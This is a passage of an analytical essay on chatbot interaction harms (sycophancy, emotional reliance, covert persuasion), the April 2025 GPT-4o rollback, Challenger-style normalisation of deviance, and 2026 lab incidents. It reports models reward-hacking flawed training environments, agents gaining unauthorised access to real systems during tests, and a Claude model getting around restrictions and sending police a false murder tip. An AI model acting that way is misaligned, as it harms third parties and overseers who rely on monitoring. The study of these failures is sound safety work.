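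Suppose a man falls out with his brother and talks to a chatbot about it every evening for a month, wanting only sympathy. Each evening the chatbot replies that his anger makes sense, which is a reasonable thing to tell someone who is upset. After thirty such replies, he is certain that he did nothing wrong and has stopped answering his brother's calls. A reviewer could recognise harmful content, such as instructions for slashing the brother's tyres, from a single answer, but would approve any one of these replies. The case also differs from misuse, such as asking for help with anonymous threats, because nobody intended the outcome.

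Ibrahim and colleagues explain why tests of single answers miss such cases. A reply that is harmless once can do harm when repeated, as it did to the brothers. Other behaviour appears only after several turns, and models tend to express more emotion and selfhood as a conversation goes on. Tests also tend to assume one typical user. Most importantly, they measure text, whereas the harm is a change in a person, so they have poor construct validity. Once researchers have studied people and found which model behaviour causes harm, developers can test for it with few resources.

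### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

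The company has not published how it weighted the rewards, but invented numbers can illustrate how this happens. Suppose training favours the answer with the higher total reward, which is a weighted average of the main reward and users' thumbs ratings.

| Answer | Main reward | Users' thumbs | Total if thumbs count for 20% | Total if thumbs count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
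| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Neither answer has changed, and users like them exactly as much as before. The flattering one wins only because their approval counts for more.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on malicious users, and none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

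The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see problems in the model's behaviour, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects user-reported examples, including one in which ChatGPT praised a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. A reviewer could have spotted the problem from that answer alone, and researchers had already published test sets for sycophancy. An ordinary test might therefore have caught some of this behavior, so the update was only partly a case of interaction harm. The cause of the sycophancy is more relevant to repeated use. OpenAI admitted that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT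 develops over time.

In May 2025, OpenAI said that it would:

- treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good;
- give more weight to testers who talk to the model;
- add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and improve its other tests and user trials;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release;
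- measure more thoroughly whether models follow its published rules for their behaviour;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

In July, Georgetown Law objected that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them. In October, OpenAI published some of the promised work, new tests and their scores, in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model. The addendum does not give a score below which OpenAI would hold a model back, or describe a launch that the company stopped because of testers' impressions. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from it whether OpenAI would now decide differently in a case like April's.

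### Chatbots and loneliness

One of the new tests concerned emotional reliance, which OpenAI had known about for more than a year. AllSides' *This is our last day together* (2024) recounts that when OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice in 2024, it saw users form emotional relationships with the model and warned that people might come to rely on it.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab then studied the problem together in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). They used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in more than 3 million conversations, without anyone reading them, and surveyed 4,076 users. Most people used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways. A small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and a company that looked only at its average user would miss this group.

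*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment with 981 people, who were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels.

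However, the researchers did not assign how long people chatted, so people may have chatted more because they were lonely. Across the whole group, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The evidence about the type of conversation is better because the researchers assigned it at random. People assigned to discuss personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who could talk about whatever they liked, but less dependent on the chatbot.

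*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied the chatbot's personality instead. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of an open model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks.

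In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. People with the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and their sadness grew faster over the month. Much of the increase came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. The relationship-seeking versions had no measurable effect on emotional or social health.

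In a study by Kirk and colleagues, about 23 per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one more person would follow this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one. Moderately warm versions produced more attachment than the warmest.

Developers usually collect ratings after a single interaction, when a warm personality is most appealing. Because the difference shrinks with repeated use, those ratings overestimate how engaging people will find that personality a month later. A company that trains on them could produce a model that its users like less over time.

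### A test for emotional reliance

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its future models. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company defined emotional reliance and asked outside mental health experts to review the definition. It distinguishes healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of users showed possible signs of heightened attachment in a given week. That would be about 750,000 people, based on the 500 million weekly users it had reported that spring.

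More than 170 clinicians contributed to this and related work, for instance by writing ideal answers or rating the model's. They agreed with one another on whether an answer was acceptable 71 to 77 per cent of the time. The contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT agreed about as often, so clinical training did not make the right answer obvious.

The test checks whether the model's answers break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy attachment. The August version of GPT-5 passed 50.7 per cent of the time and the October version 97.6 per cent. On a similar test for signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the pass rate rose from 27.3 to 92.6 per cent. OpenAI had chosen cases that its models handled badly, so the low first scores are not representative of everyday use.

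An AI model graded these answers, and in that test failures fell by 95 per cent. Clinicians also compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations about emotional reliance, and found 42 per cent fewer undesirable answers. The two comparisons used different older models, so both figures can be right, but the difference is a good reason to keep clinicians involved.

Neither comparison shows whether anyone became less dependent. A model might encourage a lonely user to see friends, as OpenAI trains its models to do, and the user might still come back every night. Finding out would require following users for weeks, as Kirk and colleagues did.

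OpenAI's safety summary for GPT-6 Astra, whose system card came out in September 2026, reports safer answers in severe cases where the danger emerges from the broader context rather than an explicit request (OpenAI). Testing such cases comes closer to examining interaction harm than testing isolated prompts does, although it still measures the model's answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, in discussing its alignment tests, that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

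### Sycophancy and overconfidence

Researchers have also tested whether agreeable chatbots make people too sure of themselves. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than those who talked to a less agreeable one, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated their chatbot's answers 9 per cent higher in quality. A 2026 version in *Science* covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did.

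The same happens with political opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, and led people to think they were more intelligent and empathetic.

Vanity is not the only possible explanation. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that even a perfectly rational person can become overconfident if a chatbot chooses examples to fit what she already believes. They use Bayes' rule, under which her belief in a hypothesis after seeing an example is proportional to

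P(example | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

Suppose a chatbot user sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and has to guess the rule. She thinks "even numbers going up by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely, and tells the chatbot the first. The chatbot offers 8, 10, 12. If ten sequences fit the narrow rule and a hundred fit the broad one, this sequence has a one in ten chance under the narrow rule and a one in a hundred chance under the broad one. Her confidence in the narrow rule should rise from 50 to 91 per cent, and a second such example takes it to 99. But the true rule is "any even numbers". Her calculation is correct, but she wrongly assumes that the chatbot picked its examples without regard to her guess.

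Batista and Griffiths tried a version of this game with 557 people. When ordinary GPT-5.1 chose the examples, 5.9 per cent found the rule, compared with 29.5 per cent when the examples were random even numbers. Ordinary GPT-5.1 also raised people's confidence about as much as a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic. The game had three rounds and typically took about five minutes, so the study shows how overconfidence can start but not whether it lasts.

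In a longer study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters in which they might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship.

Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent just as much time with other people. They were also nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask friends and family. They did not become more certain of their views than the neutral group, or rate themselves significantly higher against the average person.

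These differences are small, and the neutral chatbot was unusually restrained because the researchers had used a second AI step to remove any remaining praise. Even so, the experiment is evidence against the idea that every flattering conversation adds a little more overconfidence. It also suggests that letting people choose a chatbot's personality would not solve the problem. When 500 other people tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them.

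### Do the effects add up?

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a common assumption among people who worry about chatbots' influence, that many small nudges add up to a large change. In the study, 3,160 American voters used a purpose-built chatbot for everyday tasks. After four ordinary weeks, the researchers secretly instructed some of the chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. For eight weeks, these chatbots were to bring up the subject in passing whenever it fitted the conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

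The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively.

Part of the difference arises because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade. In a separate test on the same platform, the effect of discussing social media with a persuasive chatbot had shrunk by about 40 per cent after three weeks. If the effect on basic income faded at that rate, one open conversation would still have had about six times the effect of eight weeks of hints.

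The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added a news story and suggested topics after five weeks to create more openings. Among people who received the message, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. A hint was typically 54 words long, compared with 212 words on the subject in the open conversation.

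The effect also did not grow from week to week. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but did not change their minds any more. The covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to recommend it.

Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with a single arranged conversation probably overstate the danger to democracy. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in such experiments that AI persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers. Outside an experiment, though, people have to start the conversation themselves and choose to stay in it.

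The result is weaker evidence about interaction harm in general. Even the people with the most openings received fewer than two persuasive messages on average, so the experiment cannot show what dozens would have done. A sycophantic chatbot can flatter someone in every reply, and it tells people what they already want to believe, whereas the chatbot in the experiment argued against them. The researchers also deliberately kept its instructions mild, and a company that trained a model to persuade might make it more persuasive.

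The longer experiments suggest that different effects change differently over time. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, sadness at parting grew while enjoyment of the warmer chatbots faded. A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot also made people more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, but one conversation did not. In Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' trial, people felt better understood by the chatbot over the weeks, but not more certain. *Tailored to you* (2026), a five-day experiment with 992 people, found that personalised chatbots changed how people sought advice and shared information. A developer worried about an effect therefore has to measure it over the period in which people will use the product, because it can't be calculated by multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations.

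### Research, failure and lawsuits

A public failure prompted the new sycophancy tests. After the rollback, OpenAI wrote that it was adding them to its launch checks. Its researchers were already studying emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but the company said this work had not become part of those checks. Fang and colleagues, who included OpenAI employees, had published their experiment a month before the update.

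Research had more influence on the emotional reliance test. OpenAI says its definition of emotional reliance builds on its earlier work, and clinicians helped it decide what a good answer looks like. The company could hardly have written such a test in the six months after the rollback without already knowing what to look for. The failure helps explain the timing. In its May account, OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was that people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and it promised to make this a larger part of its safety work.

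Legal pressure was growing in the same months. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues mention lawsuits against major developers over harm to vulnerable users, a US Federal Trade Commission inquiry into companion chatbots and a Senate hearing. Kirk and colleagues write that lawsuits over the deaths of young users led to urgent reforms of safeguards. OpenAI's October documents do not give the lawsuits or the inquiry as reasons for the new tests, but a company facing legal claims has little incentive to say that they influenced it. The timing makes it likely that legal pressure had some influence on the tests, but only internal records or testimony could show how much.

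## How AI organisations come to accept risk

OpenAI launched its sycophantic update in April 2025 although some of its testers felt something was off. Sociologists have studied similar decisions in other industries, where people noticed a warning sign, discussed it and went ahead. The best-known case is the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after take-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

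### The Challenger launch

The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments to keep hot gas from escaping, and each joint had a second ring as a backup. On the morning of the accident, one joint failed to seal. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015) asked why NASA had kept flying with a joint that it knew had problems.

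Each time engineers found a problem, NASA followed much the same steps. It officially acknowledged the danger, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk and launched again. But engineers compared the new damage with what NASA had accepted last time rather than with the original design, which allowed no hot-gas damage to the rings. The dates below come from the 1986 report of the Rogers Commission, the official inquiry.

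| When | What engineers found | Why NASA carried on | What then seemed acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In tests, pressure bent the joint slightly open | The backup ring should still seal | A joint that opens a little |
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded a ring | Engineers blamed the protective putty and changed how they applied it | Some erosion, with a known cause |
| Early 1984 | More rings had eroded | In the laboratory, a ring with a deeper cut still sealed | Erosion up to the depth tested |
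| January 1985 | Gas had blown past a ring on the coldest launch so far | The backup ring held | Gas that gets past the first ring |
| April 1985 | A ring had burned through and its backup was damaged | Engineers blamed a weak leak check, and managers waived a new launch restriction before every flight | Flying with a waiver |

When gas had eroded a ring a third of the way through, NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, objected that if a beam in a bridge cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the designers never meant the beam to crack.

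Successful flights were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. *Challenger*'s last launch was the shuttle programme's 25th. If every launch had a one in 25 chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 38 per cent chance that the first 24 all succeeded.

The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying with the joints colder than 12°C. NASA's managers challenged this advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* notes that the engineers had too little data to be persuasive. They could point to the cold launch of January 1985, but gas had also blown past a ring at 24°C. The commission later showed that including the flights with no damage made the pattern much clearer. All four launches below 18°C had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer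 ones.

### How normalisation differs from rule-breaking and recklessness

Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, meaning the gradual acceptance of a known irregularity because nothing bad has yet followed from it. As she told Times Higher Education, behaviour that looks deviant to outsiders can become normal to people inside an organisation.

Vaughan had expected to find managers who knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her book, she found that nobody had broken the rules or knowingly put the crew at risk. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she writes that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'", because engineering analysis and later successful flights had convinced people that it was safe to fly.

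If an AI company requires two people to approve every safety test, an employee who skips the second signature breaks a rule. A manager who believes a model is dangerous and releases it anyway is reckless. Under normalisation, both people sign honestly but accept a result that would have failed a year earlier. The threat of punishment would do little good because they believe they are doing their jobs properly, so somebody has to compare their decision with the original standard.

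*Unsafe at any AUC*, by Joshua Kroll, Andrew Smart, Stuart Geiger and Abigail Jacobs, puts more weight on pressure. It says a few engineers repeatedly warned about low temperatures, but that pressures at NASA and Thiokol kept their warnings from prevailing. The two accounts are compatible, since Vaughan's explains why years of damage no longer seemed alarming, and pressure helps explain why Thiokol's managers gave way on the last night. Vaughan herself argued that schedules and budgets shaped what people at NASA considered reasonable, and that the division of work between offices hid the overall pattern from them.

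### Organisations with few accidents

From the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous technology with few serious accidents. Their examples included air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers, where even a junior sailor can call off a landing. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes how, according to these researchers, such organisations reward maintenance as well as invention, investigate failures without looking first for someone to blame, and treat small irregularities as information about the system even when no harm follows. NASA also investigated its damaged O-rings, but repeatedly approved further flights afterwards.

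This research is less useful for showing what prevents accidents. The researchers mostly chose organisations with good safety records, so they could not show that similar organisations with bad records lacked the same habits. Carrier crews can also learn from thousands of landings with known types of aircraft, whereas an AI developer may replace its model before staff have learned how it tends to fail.

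Companies often want to turn such findings into a "safety culture". The sociologist Susan Silbey warned in 2009 that engineers tend to treat culture as something they can install, like an operating system. Kroll and colleagues agree. A culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a captain, but that decision will stand only if the airline has already accepted that it will sometimes lose money by delaying a flight.

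NASA's history supports the warning. It reorganised its safety work after *Challenger*, but Vaughan describes in a later preface how a similar decision-making process preceded the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* and another seven people in 2003. Foam had broken off the fuel tank on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat this as a maintenance problem.

### Six lessons from past disasters

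Kroll and colleagues draw six lessons from disasters in several industries and argue that AI developers have not learned them. Their evidence about AI varies a good deal.

| Lesson | Earlier disaster | Case from AI or computing | Evidence about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | *Challenger* | The health algorithm that predicted cost | An outside study of one system |
| Incentives favour growth over safety | Boeing 737 MAX | None in particular | Analogy |
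| Constant rush uses up safety margins | Chernobyl | None in particular | Analogy |
| Organisations suppress bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Instagram's effects on teenage girls | A former Meta employee's testimony |
| Safe parts do not guarantee a safe system | Chernobyl | A faulty security update that crashed computers worldwide | Analogy with ordinary software |
| Designers push responsibility on to operators | Air France 447 | The Uber crash | An accident investigation |

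Silicon Valley Bank is the closest parallel to the O-rings. The bank's risk staff ran a stress test that showed it would be vulnerable if interest rates rose, and the bank then changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its customers withdrew their money so fast that it collapsed.

Three of the lessons therefore have some support from AI systems or the companies that run them, but none of the cases comes from a company training the most advanced models. The method also has a weakness, because the researchers started with disasters and looked for their causes, without counting the many organisations that rush and don't cause a disaster.

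Kroll and colleagues also reject questions about the risk of AI "as a disaster in itself" or from hypothetical future inventions, because they think such questions distract from how real systems fail. This position became harder to defend in 2026, when AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during testing. Better management might have contained the agents, but what the models had learned to do also helped cause the break-ins.

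### Ethics staff inside technology companies

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to raise concerns and bring ethics into product development. They found that companies' practices did not match their stated policies.

The workers described three obstacles. Their companies organised work around product launches, so concerns that might delay a launch were unwelcome. Managers rewarded what they could measure, and ethical problems were hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on to learn what other teams were building. Ethics staff had no formal authority, so they had to persuade colleagues one at a time. They took a personal risk each time they objected, and this risk was greatest for people from marginalised groups.

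This is direct evidence for the lesson about incentives, which Kroll and colleagues illustrate only by analogy. The two studies are not fully independent, because Andrew Smart of Google Research worked on both. Interviews also can't show how often a company ignored a well-founded concern, though they do show how staff experienced their work.

Kallina and colleagues (2025), cited in *Unsafe at any AUC*, studied how American AI companies consult outsiders. The companies mostly sought commercially useful opinions, usually started late, and rarely included non-users whom a product would affect. There seems to be no comparable fieldwork on the teams that test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. These teams may have more influence than the ethics staff of 2023, but outsiders mostly know about them from what the companies publish.

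### Missed warnings at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company's checks on its training environments fell short. Environments are practice tasks with automatic scoring, and much of a model's training takes place in them. Some have flaws that reward cheating, and Anthropic has found that these environments contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour later. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones for human review, but reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

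Reviewers who see many false alarms may come to treat every alarm as routine, which would be normalisation. But the reviewers may simply have had too much to check. To distinguish between these explanations, we would need to know whether their standards had loosened over time, which Anthropic does not report.

Anthropic responded differently from NASA, which had continued to launch shuttles while engineers worked on a better joint. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than a tenth of the environments, and reinstated those only after they were fixed. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old work.

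The clean-up largely did not cover the tests that Anthropic and its partners ran on models. On 30 July, the company disclosed that models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. A partner's test environment had an unintended internet connection. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in tests of what a model can do, and Anthropic had relied largely on the environment's settings to contain them.

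*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan, of the think tank GovAI, said AI companies often run models internally without key safeguards. He said this may have contributed to some of the year's incidents, but did not say which. He also doubted that published safety tests reflect how companies use their models internally. OpenAI acknowledged that it had deliberately left safeguards off during a test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

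There is a good technical reason to remove safeguards for a test, but doing so can come to seem safe if no test goes wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a test that went wrong in January and was missed by the company's first search, which covered about 141,000 records of model activity. Staff found the incident in August while gathering records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

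NASA's engineers could usually inspect the damaged rings because ships recovered the boosters from the sea. Anthropic, by contrast, did not know about the January incident for about seven months, so it could not have grown used to it. This failure of detection is arguably a more basic problem for AI developers than normalisation, because an organisation cannot respond to near misses it does not know about.

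### The false tip in Philadelphia

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases in which Claude models got around restrictions or submitted forms on real websites when they should not have. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact.

In one incident, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while carrying out test tasks on randomly chosen websites. The police website marked the tip as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them.

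According to the Straits Times article *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the company told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to report it.

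The nine days are open to criticism, but the 72 days are better evidence about the company's safeguards. A test that sends a model to real websites can affect strangers as soon as it starts, and nobody at Anthropic was checking this one closely enough to see that it had. Once Anthropic noticed, it shut down the test, added a check for future ones and switched off internet access for all its internal testing. It published its own account two days after telling the police. The case is good evidence of weak monitoring followed by fairly prompt disclosure. It would be evidence of drift only if staff had seen earlier false submissions and done nothing, and the public record contains no sign of that.

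### A risk report and its reviewers

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks from its models. One of those risks is that AI will speed up AI research so much that safety work cannot keep pace. In the public version of its August 2026 report, the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR was allowed to read. In that version, the company's best estimate was just below two, and it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

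METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

This comes closer than any other event of 2026 to what Vaughan described. The statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, and an honest person could have signed it. But readers would have learned only that the company was below the line, not that its own staff thought it might be above it. This was the second such criticism. The first came from METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which found that the February edition did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

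Other evidence points away from drift. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic raised its rating for one risk, misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its filters. An organisation that was normalising risk would be more likely to leave its ratings unchanged as the evidence got worse. But an organisation can also raise a risk rating and still accept the risk. In 1982 NASA reclassified the shuttle's joint as a part with no reliable backup, then waived the rule against flying with such a part.

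Anthropic also gave its critic, METR, access to private data and let it publish an unfavourable judgement. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore cannot check METR's judgement. Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on what it expected from future models, so the filing does not show that METR changed the company's mind.

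### Employees' doubts

Axios reported in November 2026 that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies' strongest internal models could ever be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Some thought the problems were fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

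People who have normalised a risk no longer worry about it, so widespread worry suggests that normalisation has not gone far. It does not show that the companies will act, since Thiokol's engineers were also worried and their managers overruled them. The report also relies on insiders' accounts and cannot show how many employees share these doubts, or whether they raised them with managers first. What the companies do with the models in question will be better evidence.

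### Consequences for technical work

A developer can guard against gradually accepting more risk by recording near misses. Airlines give pilots some protection from punishment when they report their own mistakes, because the airlines would otherwise hear about far fewer. AI companies have an advantage because software can record everything a model does. Their records should also include uneventful runs, which show when problems don't occur. Thiokol's engineers lost their argument against launching Challenger partly because they left out the flights with undamaged O-rings.

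Such records are most useful when outsiders can trace a decision through them. Kroll and colleagues distinguish this traceability from mere transparency. Programmers' tools save every change to software, but the reasons are often recorded only in scattered notes. If a reviewer dismisses a flag on a training environment, the log should record who did so and under which criterion. A second reviewer could then judge a sample of old cases by the original criterion without seeing the first decision. Documentation can also become a formality, and a company can bury a worrying fact in thousands of pages. Anthropic's search for the January incident suggests that it helps if an outsider asks for the records.

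Release criteria work best when a company sets them before it sees the results. Suppose that each month a company hides 50 flawed environments among those its reviewers check. The reviewers catch 48 in January, 47 in February, and one fewer every month after that. A drop of one from the month before never looks alarming. If the company had decided in advance to stop training whenever reviewers caught fewer than 45, it would stop in May.

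Google and other companies already apply this idea to keeping websites running. A team that promises 99.9 per cent availability can have about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days, which engineers call its error budget. When outages have used up the budget, the team stops launching new features. *Unsafe at any AUC* notes that executives can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately burdensome and requires a written review afterwards. Companies have a financial reason to keep the rule for websites, because they lose money when a site goes down, but they may lose money by delaying an AI model. An error budget also treats some failure as acceptable, which is reasonable for a slow website but not for a catastrophe.

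Fixed criteria can go out of date, since a test that was hard for one model may be trivial for the next. A company then has to revise them, but it can do so before the new model's results arrive. It should also decide how to treat an estimate just below a threshold, such as 1.97 when the threshold is 2. One option is to assume the model has crossed the threshold unless the evidence clearly shows otherwise.

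None of this matters unless someone can stop the work. Companies sometimes appoint an official critic, but experiments on group decisions have found that assigned dissent has little effect when others see it as a formality. Kroll and colleagues argue that the organisation must agree beforehand which concerns will be decisive, so that staff do not have to win the argument each time. Anthropic's April freeze and OpenAI's two pauses in training, which Gioino mentions, show that both companies can stop when their leaders want to, but it is less clear who could make them stop otherwise.

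Anthropic published the changes it made to its monitoring and test environments after July, along with the incidents that prompted them. The changes came from its own failures rather than from sociological research, although a reader of Vaughan would have recommended many of them.

### Incident reports in California and New York

State laws now require some developers to report safety incidents to the government. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which borrows much from it, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The description of New York's terms below is based on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

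| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of the most computationally expensive models | Large developers of such models, with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also protects employees who report serious dangers, which could matter to staff like those Axios described.

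New York's deadline is much stricter than California's. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic told the police nine days after discovering the tip, which is within California's limit for a reportable incident but well outside New York's. Neither deadline would have shortened the 72 days before the discovery, because both start when a developer learns of an incident. A company with poor monitoring can therefore comply with the law while reporting very little.

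The tip would probably not have been reportable anyway. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and model theft that leads to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Only this last category can include an event that has not yet harmed anyone. By this standard, most of the O-ring damage on shuttle flights before the loss of *Challenger* would not have had to be reported.

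## Why technical and social researchers seldom work together

Researchers have also begun to study AI safety as a field, asking who funds it, who writes papers with whom, and what its members accept as evidence. Their work helps explain why so few social findings have led to documented changes in technical work. Technical and social researchers have separate funders, conferences and career paths, and technical researchers have reasons to doubt what social research can offer them.

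### Lazar and Nelson's claim

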